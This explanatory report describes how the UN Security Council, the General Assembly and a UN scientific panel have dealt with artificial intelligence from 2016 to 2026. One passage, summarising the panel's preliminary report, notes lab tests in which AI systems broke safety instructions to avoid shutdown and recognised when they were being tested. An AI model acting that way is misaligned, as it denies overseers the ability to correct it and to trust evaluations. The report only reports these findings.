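# "Aware but Unwired": NYU's 2026 report on the UN Security Council and artificial intelligence

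## The Security Council, its powers and the NYU report in brief

*Aware but Unwired* is a report on how the United Nations Security Council deals with artificial intelligence (AI) in conflict. New York University's Center on International Cooperation (CIC) published it in early September 2026 under the main title *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*. CIC calls the Council "aware" because it knows AI bears on peace and security. Its members have debated the subject repeatedly, issued statements and heard warnings from the UN Secretary-General, company leaders and academics. CIC calls the Council "unwired" because it has no working arrangements for acting on that knowledge, such as regular access to technical experts or a habit of raising AI when it discusses a particular war. It matters which UN body takes up AI because their powers differ. The Council can impose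 sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions can bind every member state, but any one of five countries can block it. The General Assembly, where all member states sit, has set up processes and expert bodies on AI but can only make recommendations.

The Center on International Cooperation describes itself as a research center and think tank working on applied policy across politics, security, justice, development and humanitarian issues. Its projects include work on multilateral AI governance, fragile states, and cooperation between the UN and the international financial institutions.

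Security Council Report, a New York research group that has followed the Council since 2005, reached this diagnosis before CIC. Its *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), published that March, concluded that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose". Its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) had already described members as increasingly conscious of AI's effects but split over whether the Council should deal with them. CIC adds a list of five practical gaps and a case for adapting the Council's existing tools instead of creating a new body. How far that case holds depends a good deal on the Council's procedure.

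### Members, votes and the veto

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Elected members cannot serve two terms in a row. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions.

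Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) explains that a decision of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. That negative vote is called the veto, although the word does not appear in the Charter. An abstention does not block a decision, so permanent members often abstain to let through texts they dislike. Diplomats also speak of a "hidden" veto when the sponsors of a draft never put it to a vote because they expect a permanent member to reject it.

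Procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. They include adding an item to the Council's agenda and inviting an outside speaker. CIC argues for adaptation partly because a new agenda item or a dedicated subsidiary body would need a degree of consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. For the agenda item, this is a political judgement, since the rules allow nine members to add one over a permanent member's objection. It is less clear whether creating a subsidiary body is procedural. In 1949 the Assembly recommended that the Council treat it as such, but the Council never acted on the recommendation.

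Council members sometimes force a vote on whether to discuss a subject. Of the ten procedural votes the Council held between 2014 and 2018, seven were of this kind, and four of those were about human rights in North Korea. But winning the vote only secures a meeting. Any resulting resolution can still be vetoed, so CIC's political judgement is probably sound even where the formal obstacle is lower than the report's wording suggests.

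Agreement on the Council has become scarcer. The Council adopted 44 resolutions and eight presidential statements in 2025, according to the United Nations transcript of the Assembly's session on the Council's work. Only 61 per cent of the resolutions, or about 27, had the support of all fifteen members, according to Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025*. Vetoes fell to their lowest level since 2021, according to the United Nations' own review of the year, but this is weak evidence of harmony because the count excludes drafts that sponsors abandoned before a vote.

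### The presidency, and how a subject gets a meeting

The presidency of the Council rotates monthly among its members in the English alphabetical order of country names. A full round takes fifteen months, so an elected member presides once or twice during its term. The president chairs the meetings and plans the month's programme of work. Reporting deadlines and the expiry dates of mandates fix much of that programme in advance, but each president adds events on subjects it cares about, which diplomats call signature events.

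AI has mostly reached the Council's formal meetings through the rotating presidency. South Korea used its turn in September 2025 to hold a high-level open debate on AI, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. It did not need a new agenda item because, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* notes, the debate took place under an existing broad one, "Maintenance of international peace and security". However, the next president may have other interests. Security Council Report found that engagement with new technologies had been sporadic for this reason, since the Council has neither a dedicated agenda item nor a standing reporting cycle to bring the subject back.

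A president also needs the other members to agree to the month's programme. Members disagreed over a meeting on Nicaragua in September 2018 and a meeting on Kosovo in February 2019, and both months began without a programme.

The kind of meeting matters as much as the theme. The table runs from the most formal to the least.

| Format | Status | Who takes part | What it takes to hold one |
|---|---|---|---|
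| Open debate | Formal, public, with an official record | Council members, plus other states that ask to speak | A place in the agreed programme; nine votes if members disagree over the agenda |
| Briefing | Formal, usually public, with an official record | UN officials or invited speakers, then Council members | The same |
| "Any other business" | A standing item in closed consultations, with no official record | Council members, sometimes with UN staff | One member that wants to raise a matter; it does not generally need consensus |
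| Informal interactive dialogue | Closed and informal, with no official record | All Council members, with invited states, organisations or experts | The president convenes and chairs it, outside the published programme |
| Arria-formula meeting | Informal, with no official outcome | Whoever the organisers invite; Council members may stay away | One or more Council members willing to organise it |

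Members use the formats in the lower rows for subjects too awkward for the Council chamber. In March 2020 Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States used "any other business" to raise a cyberattack that had hit institutions in Georgia the previous October. They did not have to win over the members that would have opposed a formal meeting, but there is no public record of what members said to one another in the room.

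Informal interactive dialogues began as a similar compromise. In February 2009 the African Union and the Arab League wanted to talk to the Council about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Some members objected to a formal meeting, so everyone met in a conference room instead. The format has since become more popular, and the United Nations reported a marked increase in 2025. The Council used it to discuss practical uses of AI on 2 September 2026, and that discussion is the most recent event that CIC cites as a sign of awareness. Anyone outside the room has to rely on what participants choose to disclose.

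Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 invited his Council colleagues to have coffee with a Franciscan priest who had seen the violence in Bosnia. The priest represented neither a state nor the UN, and no existing format would have let him brief them in private. Many Arria-formula meetings are now open to all UN members and streamed live online. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the companion website to a standard manual on Council practice, dates this change to the years after 2012.

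Arria-formula meetings produce no official outcome and commit nobody to anything, including the members who attend, but they can lead to formal action. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* gives the example of a meeting that Poland organised in December 2018 on people with disabilities in armed conflict. Six months later the Council adopted a resolution on the subject. An Arria-formula meeting on AI is therefore some evidence of interest, and occasionally a first step towards such action.

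### What the Council can adopt

Of the three kinds of text that come up constantly in the record on AI, a resolution is the strongest. The Council uses resolutions to set up peace operations, impose sanctions or authorise force. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Not every line of it is binding. States must comply when the Council "decides" something, but "calls upon" normally signals a recommendation. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that the wording, the discussions behind it and the Charter provisions the Council invoked all help determine whether a line is binding.

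Like a resolution, a presidential statement is a formal decision, but it ranks lower. It needs the consent of all fifteen members, and the president either reads it out at a public meeting or announces that members have agreed to it. A press statement also needs everyone's agreement but is not a decision. The Council uses press statements to react quickly, for instance to a terrorist attack.

A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution, but it can be harder to get when a subject divides the Council. A resolution can pass with six members abstaining, while one determined objection can block a presidential statement, even if it comes from an elected member with no veto. Seeking the agreement of all fifteen members also tends to remove any language that would commit anyone to a next step. A presidential statement that mentions technology is therefore good evidence of what every member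 will accept, but little evidence of what a majority would support.

For most of the countries on its agenda, the Council has a "penholder", a member that drafts the texts and leads the negotiations. By around 2010, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had shared out most of these roles. According to the Security Council Report handbook, those three usually agreed a draft, then negotiated with China and Russia, and only then showed it to the elected members, often close to the vote. Elected members complained, and some have since become co-penholders. Still, anyone who wants AI to appear in the Council's work on a given conflict (the country file, in UN shorthand) has to persuade the penholder first.

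### From persuasion to force

The Council's powers over disputes come mainly from two chapters of the Charter. Under Chapter VI, it can investigate a situation that might lead to international friction, urge the parties to negotiate and recommend terms of settlement, but it cannot coerce them. Under Chapter VII, it can order sanctions or authorise military action, but only after it has made one of three findings under Article 39: aggression, a breach of the peace, or a threat to the peace.

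Sanctions today usually mean arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes aimed at particular people and groups. The Council normally creates a committee of all fifteen members to oversee each set of measures. Most committees are supported by a panel of independent experts who investigate violations, identify supply routes and suggest how to tighten enforcement. The Council also has peace operations on the ground. Depending on their mandate, they protect civilians, help disarm fighters, rebuild police forces or monitor an arms embargo. For CIC's purposes, these are the Council's most useful tools because they already gather facts in the places where armed groups and governments might use AI.

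They are also among the most contested. In the first half of 2025, seven of the Council's 16 resolutions passed without unanimous support, and four of those seven dealt with sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). A proposal to give a panel of experts a new technical task therefore has to get through one of the Council's harder recurring negotiations.

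### What the General Assembly does instead

All 193 member states have a seat and a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can discuss almost any question, adopt recommendations, commission studies, set up long-running negotiations and draw the Council's attention to a dangerous situation. It cannot impose sanctions, and under the Charter it should not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council requests them.

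In return, the Council must send the Assembly an annual report. According to the United Nations summary of the 2026 debate on that report, Ecuador asked for more openness about cases where the Council had been unable to act. Ecuador was speaking for a group of states that campaigns for better working methods. The Assembly cannot make the Council answer such requests.

Many governments would like to keep rule-making in the Assembly because they have a vote there. In a 2024 Council debate on cyber threats, Egypt warned against using the Council "as a legislative body". Members that want the Council to do more on technology mostly accept this. They propose that the Assembly keep developing norms while the Council applies them to particular conflicts.

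The control of small arms is a precedent for that arrangement. In 2001 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a programme of action on the illicit trade, with commitments on national regulation, stockpiles and the marking and tracing of weapons. The Council then pursued the problem slowly, country by country, with arms embargoes, panels of experts to investigate breaches and peacekeepers with orders to collect weapons. It first debated small arms as a subject of their own in 1999 but did not adopt a general resolution on them until 2013, after years of dealing with them in individual conflicts.

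Security Council Report offers this history as a possible model for cyber threats, while cautioning that the two fields are not directly analogous. The comparison with AI is even looser. States had agreed a common programme on small arms before the Council did most of its work on them, but there was no long-standing negotiation among governments on AI and security to draw on. Software also seldom carries anything like the markings that often let investigators trace a rifle.

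## 2016 to 2024: how technology and then AI reached the Council

The Security Council had been dealing with other technologies for more than twenty years when it held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. It started with terrorists' use of communications in 2001, took up surveillance drones for peacekeepers in 2013, and began to discuss cybersecurity as a separate subject in 2016. Members brought many of the habits and disagreements from those years to AI.

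### Counter-terrorism and peacekeeping drones

Technology first came up as part of problems the Council was already working on. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September. Among other measures, it called on states to share information faster about terrorist groups' use of communications technologies, and it created a Counter-Terrorism Committee to follow up. Later resolutions dealt with online incitement, recruitment and fundraising. Security Council Report found that the Council has engaged with technology more consistently under counter-terrorism than under any other agenda item.

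Even here, members were slower to agree on anything to do with the internet. As of March 2026, the only Council resolution to use the word "cybersecurity" was Resolution 2341, adopted in February 2017 on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists. The word appears in a long list of protective measures. In October 2022 the Counter-Terrorism Committee met in India and announced that it would write voluntary guidance on drones, new financial technologies and the internet. It adopted principles on drones in December 2023 and on financial technologies in January 2025, but had adopted none on the internet by March 2026. Security Council Report attributes the delay partly to political sensitivity.

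In December 2012, after a rebellion by the M23 group had worsened security in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Secretary-General proposed giving the UN mission there unarmed surveillance drones. The Council took note of the plan the following month but left the wider legal, financial and technical questions to other UN bodies. In March 2013 it added the drones to the mission's mandate, to watch for weapons and fighters crossing the eastern border. Some states worried about sovereignty and access to the data, but the Council had a mission on the ground, a specific job for the drones and a mandate it could amend. It had nothing comparable when it turned to cybersecurity and later to AI.

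### Cybersecurity and the habit of meeting informally

Spain and Senegal organised the first Arria-formula meeting devoted to cybersecurity on 28 November 2016. Security Council Report's *Open Arria-formula Meeting on Cybersecurity* (2016) lists the announced briefers as an executive of the telecoms company Telefónica and Daniel Stauffacher, president of the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and conflict. According to ICT4Peace's account of the meeting, Stauffacher urged the Council to do more to prevent conflict in cyberspace.

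From that meeting to the end of 2025, Security Council Report counted 23 Council meetings specifically about technology. It describes nearly two-thirds of them as Arria-formula meetings, but its list includes 13 of these and one informal interactive dialogue, which together make up about 61 per cent of the total.

| Year | Formal | Informal | Lead organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 1 | Spain and Senegal |
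| 2017–2018 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | Peru |
| 2020 | 0 | 3 | Estonia; Indonesia; a group of nine members |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | Estonia (two, one with the United Kingdom); China; India; Kenya |
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | United Kingdom; Albania (two, with the United States and the United Arab Emirates) |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | South Korea, Switzerland and the United States (two each) |
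| 2025 | 1 | 2 | Greece; South Korea; United States |

The count leaves out meetings where technology was only part of the subject, such as Ukraine's March 2017 meeting on hybrid warfare. It also leaves out the few occasions when members discussed a particular incident, as they did over Georgia in 2020 and Lebanon in 2024. It therefore understates how often members talked about technology but is a fair guide to how often they set time aside for it.

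The organisers' column explains much of the pattern. Technology had no agenda item or reporting cycle to bring it back to the Council, so meetings depended on which members cared about it. Estonia made cybersecurity a priority of its campaign for a Council seat, and it helped organise five of the eight technology meetings in 2020 and 2021. Its term then ended, and the Council held one such meeting in 2022. Three sponsors organised the six meetings in 2024, the busiest year. Two of them, South Korea and Switzerland, were elected members with fixed terms.

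An informal Arria-format meeting also let members avoid an argument about whether the Council should discuss cyber threats at all, because it could not produce an outcome that competed with the General Assembly's. Russia has long held that the subject belongs in the Assembly, where it introduced the first resolution on information security in 1998. Governments had negotiated there since, in small expert groups from 2004 and, from 2019, also in a working group open to every state.

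China's position was less predictable. In May 2021 it became the first permanent member to organise an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies, and it suggested the Council pay more attention to how they affect issues already on its agenda, according to Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2021). But when the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and said it preferred other forums.

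Informal meetings also had practical advantages. In October 2021, Kenya and the UN's genocide prevention office brought Facebook, TikTok and Twitter into a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech. Security Council Report judged that the companies were probably more candid about their internal policies than they would have been in public.

### Why Estonia dropped its draft statement

Estonia tried to turn this talk into an agreed text. On 29 June 2021 its prime minister, Kaja Kallas, chaired the Council's first formal meeting on cybersecurity, an open debate held by video link. Estonia invited states to reaffirm international law and the "framework of responsible State behaviour" in its concept note for the debate, *Maintaining international peace and security in cyberspace* (UN Security Council, 2021). The framework centres on eleven voluntary norms that governments had worked out in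 the Assembly. One norm is that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations.

Most speakers followed the note, restating positions from the Assembly and spending comparatively little time on what cyber threats meant for the Council's own work. Estonia then sounded out members one by one on a draft presidential statement. The draft expressed concern about malicious uses of information technology, recalled that existing legal obligations applied to states' conduct online, and recognised the Assembly's progress.

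Members broadly supported these aims but could not agree on the text. According to Security Council Report, the main obstacles were disagreement over the language on international law and some members' fear that a Council text would pre-empt or interfere with the negotiations in the Assembly. Since a presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, Estonia did not take the draft further.

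The first obstacle is surprising, because all five permanent members had accepted in UN negotiations that international law applies in cyberspace. However, they disagreed about how it applies. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a cyber operation with grave enough effects can count as an armed attack, which would give the victim a right to self-defence. Russia sees no consensus on that point and has argued that existing rules should not apply automatically. China has urged caution, partly to avoid legitimising conflict online. A short sentence on the law could therefore look like a concession to one side. It is not publicly known which members objected to Estonia's wording.

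### AI gets a formal meeting

The Council's first meeting on AI was a formal one. The United Kingdom held it on 18 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, as a signature event of its Council presidency, and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired it. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the planned speakers as UN Secretary-General António Guterres, co-founder Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

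In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres said he was "shocked and impressed" by generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. He asked the Council to "exercise leadership on AI" and to point the way to common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight (UN News, *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, 2023). He also proposed a new UN entity for AI (VOA, *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

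Clark told members that governments should work together on safe AI and not leave control to the private sector alone. Zeng wanted near-term and long-term strategies to stop a future superintelligence from causing human extinction. Glenn (2023) summarizes both statements in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*.

These were large requests, and hardly any matched something the Council does. It can impose sanctions or give a peacekeeping mission a new task, but it is not set up to supervise an industry. Member states' replies were just as general. China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and backed a central coordinating role for the UN, while the United States warned against using the technology to censor or repress people, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Brazil wanted the Council to be ready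 to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned that concentrating the discussion there would treat too much of the subject as a security matter.

The next meeting, on 19 December 2023, had a narrower focus. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised it under the Arria formula to discuss how AI affects hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. The Council had already addressed part of this subject in June, when it unanimously adopted resolution 2686. The resolution, drafted by the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, expressed concern about violence fuelled by hate speech and false information, including on social media. AI added the prospect of deepfakes and other synthetic material, produced cheaply and in bulk, that could inflame a conflict or discredit aid workers. This focus tied the discussion to missions and mandates, a link the July meeting had mostly lacked. However,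 both organisers left the Council at the end of December.

### The presidential statement of October 2024

The Council had no regular reporting on technology, and during 2024 several states tried to introduce it. At an open debate on cyber threats in June, South Korea said that the Council could ask for regular reports on how those threats affected its mandate, and the United Arab Emirates proposed an annual report from the Secretary-General. Switzerland tried something similar for science as a whole.

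It prepared with an Arria-formula meeting in May and briefings for Council members in Geneva in August, then scheduled a formal meeting for 21 October on anticipating the effects of scientific developments. The main focus was neurotechnology, devices that connect to the brain or nervous system. Two of the four expected briefers were neuroscientists, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on "Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments"* (2024).

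Switzerland circulated a draft presidential statement on 4 October and negotiated it under the silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a member objects before a deadline. Members objected three times before the Council adopted the statement on the day of the meeting. As of March 2026, it was the only text the Council had adopted on technology as a subject in its own right.

The 2024 *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (S/PRST/2024/6) has ten paragraphs and never mentions artificial intelligence. The closest reference is to the convergence of scientific fields, which the Council said could bring an "unprecedented acceleration in capabilities" with both benefits and risks for peace. In most of the rest, the Council acknowledges principles and processes, including the General Assembly's work, international law and women's access to science.

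Only the last paragraph commits the Council to do anything. Members expressed their "continued commitment to take into account scientific advances more systematically". They qualified this with "where appropriate" and "in line with its mandate", and limited it to effects on international peace and security. The paragraph sets no date and assigns no tasks, so it would be hard to show that the Council had broken the commitment.

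The first draft was more practical. It invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances when the UN analyses conflicts and plans missions, to brief the Council on the subject every year, and to cover it in his reports on the situations on the Council's agenda. That paragraph was removed at one member's request. References to expert advice and partnerships with scientists were also cut, as was a line saying that the Council should "anticipate" the effects of new science as well as take them into account. References to humanitarian law and human rights law were removed at one member's request, leaving a general mention of international law. Some members got language added, notably on sharing technology with poorer countries.

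Security Council Report does not name the member behind either set of cuts or say whether the same member was behind both. Russia argued at the meeting that the Council should not encroach on the Assembly's special committee on peacekeeping. That position would be consistent with removing a reference to peace operations, but it does not prove that Russia asked for the removal.

A lack of information or fear of extra work does not easily explain the refusal. The Secretary-General already reported to the Assembly on science, technology and international security, and had issued his latest report that July. An annual briefing would mainly have brought similar material into the Council. The Council had also accepted some reporting on technology before. In August 2021, at a debate organised by India, all fifteen members agreed a presidential statement on technology in peacekeeping that encouraged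 the Secretary-General to include updates in his regular reports. The comparison is imperfect because the membership had changed by 2024 and relations among the permanent members were worse. Still, India had asked for updates on equipment in missions the Council itself had created, while Switzerland's draft could have brought almost any scientific development into almost any country discussion.

Two months later, on 19 December 2024, the United States used its presidency to hold the Council's second formal meeting on AI. Guterres warned that every delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk, according to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*. He asked for human control over decisions to use force and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.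 A representative of Meta's AI research team also briefed the Council. Slovenia, an elected member, asked for briefings on AI that would help members respond to the risks within existing mandates and in the country situations already before them. The Council adopted no text on AI at the meeting.

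## 2025 to August 2026: the rest of the UN builds AI expertise

The Security Council's December 2024 meeting on AI ended without a text. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes as the Assembly's first on military AI. Over the next twenty months, the Assembly's work produced a Secretary-General's report, a three-day exchange among governments, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual global forum. The Council held one informal meeting and one open debate on AI in 2025 and adopted nothing on the subject.

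### Two resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored resolution 79/239 (2024) under the title *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. In it, member states affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. They also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and risks, concentrating on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts was already discussing in Geneva. The preamble leaves out civilian AI.

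The vote on 24 December 2024 was 159 in favour and 2 against, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea cast the two negative votes, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The other four permanent members of the Council voted yes, as did Israel.

In June 2025, Guterres published A/80/78, the report the Assembly had asked for. It drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That is about one member state in six. A similar request on autonomous weapons the year before drew submissions from 73 states, and the chapter suggests that governments had thought more about that subject. The 2025 report is a useful first inventory, but it says little about what most governments wanted.

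The states that replied saw benefits in speed and precision, and listed uses such as surveillance, logistics, cyber defence and peacekeeping. Their worries included less time for targeting decisions, loss of human control over force, escalation through miscalculation and a widening gap between advanced militaries and the rest. They named eleven priorities for further talks, among them common definitions, data handling, and AI systems that directly support combat. In his own conclusions, Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

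The Assembly took a small step in that direction with resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea again sponsored. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and to international organisations, academics, civil society and companies. UNODA was to support the meeting and write a factual summary for the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security.

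The Assembly adopted this modest text on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel and the United States had backed the 2024 resolution, as had Argentina, which now abstained. The United States argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Israel and the United States also took a harder line when voting on autonomous weapons that year. Bruun and colleagues attribute that shift to the change of US administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to the wording, among other factors.

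### What governments disputed in Geneva

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Governments from every region, academics and civil society groups attended, but the United States did not. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) adds that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the sector took no active part. The meeting therefore lacked input from several of the governments and firms that know most about how these systems perform in war.

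The thirteen sessions began with the meaning of "AI in the military domain", then covered the technology's life cycle, nuclear weapons, cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and unintended escalation. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and could lead to civilian deaths. They disagreed over what to do, with options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

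Joris and her co-authors, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, thought the official sessions were too narrow. Delegates focused mainly on humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and mentioned human rights law mostly in passing. They treated data as a neutral input, although military systems routinely rely on biometric records and on movement patterns gathered through mass surveillance. They also paid little attention to the companies that supply cloud services and general-purpose models to armies. The authors advocate a larger role for human rights law, but their point about suppliers does not depend on that, because rules that address only armies do not cover the companies that build the commercial models armies buy.

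States also disagreed about where the talks should go next. Most wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a negotiating body that any member state can join. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Every member state belongs to the Commission, and any one of them can block a decision there. The Commission had been unable to meet formally in 2026 because the United States objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies. Just Security calls the Russian proposal perhaps mischievous for that reason.

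The participants agreed to keep talking but did not agree on what form the talks should take. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months preparing options for the Assembly's autumn session. But the First Committee would meet in October, and a conference in Geneva would not decide until November whether the expert group on autonomous weapons should continue. Many governments wanted to know that decision before committing to another forum.

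One lasting institution came out of that week, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened in Geneva on 17 June to combine research, dialogue and training. Governments still had no standing process of their own on military AI at the end of August.

### A Scientific Panel limited to non-military AI

The Assembly handled civilian AI separately and, at first, with less argument. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations, which followed from a promise world leaders made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel assesses existing research and publishes an annual report,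 which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss that report and AI policy in general.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot be UN employees, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General picked 40 names and put them to the Assembly as a single list.

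The United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of Panel members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on its core missions, including peace and security. The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Panel has two members from the United States and two from China.

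The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. It elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Panel's mandate excludes military AI. The preamble of resolution 79/325 confines the work of both new bodies to "the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this language over successive drafts. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that the June 2025 draft said only that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The July draft replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the restriction from the resolution to everything the two bodies do. A preamble normally carries less weight than the numbered paragraphs that follow it, but the Panel has accepted the limit and repeats it when publicly describing its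 mandate.

This means the Council cannot turn to the Panel for answers to many of the questions that a war raises most directly. The Panel can study the commercial models that military systems are built on, but not how an army's targeting software performs or how commanders use AI systems that recommend courses of action. If the Panel found that a general-purpose model was unreliable, that would matter to a Council member worried about the model's use in a command post, but the member would have to work out what the finding meant for military use without the Panel's help.

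The border is also unclear in places because the resolution does not define "military purposes". The Panel has to decide for itself whether its remit covers an armed group's use of a commercial chatbot, or a state's use of deepfakes before an invasion. Resolution 79/239 has the opposite restriction and excludes civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues describe the result as a clear separation within the UN, but companies sell the same models to military and civilian customers.

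### The Panel's first findings and the Global Dialogue

On 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. The Panel found that AI capabilities were improving quickly, with progress accelerating in some areas, and that methods for managing the risks were not keeping up. It paid particular attention to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

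The Panel did not cover military uses of AI, but several of its findings bear on security. Criminals were already using AI to help with cyberattacks. Persuasive falsehoods that are cheap to produce were weakening the shared sense of reality that public trust depends on. The Panel warned that as capabilities grow, novices may be able to misuse AI in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. It cites estimates that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, which means that two countries with a veto on the Security Council together controlled about 90 per cent.

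The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence is solid, it may be too late to act. Most countries, including many rich ones, could not assess the most capable models themselves. The Council's elected members are often among these countries, so they depend on what companies and the major powers tell them unless someone else provides an independent assessment.

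The report has limits as evidence. The Panel had little time and reviewed other people's research without running its own tests. Its members broadly agreed on the text, but none had to endorse every point. According to the United Nations, a first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Between reports, the Panel can also publish short briefs on particular subjects, such as its later briefing on AI agents.

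Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, some states were missing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes all 193 member states sitting at the same table, which is better read as a description of who could attend.

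The Dialogue has no power to regulate. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, the skills and infrastructure poorer countries need, human rights and the protection of children. These are far removed from the Council's work, partly because the Dialogue, like the Panel, is limited to non-military AI. A second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs have a harder task, because resolution 79/325 requires them to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for governing AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it difficult to agree on anything specific.

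### The Council's meetings and statements in 2025

The Council's work on AI in 2025 began on 4 April, when Greece led an Arria-formula meeting on using safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI to maintain peace and security.

South Korea then held the Council's first open debate on AI on 24 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather in New York. In its concept note, South Korea asked how to gain the benefits of AI while reducing the risks, and what role the Council should play. Many governments, including some from outside the Council, sent presidents, prime ministers or foreign ministers. The debate drew more participants, and more senior ones, than most events the Assembly had organised on military AI, but South Korea did not seek a decision from it.

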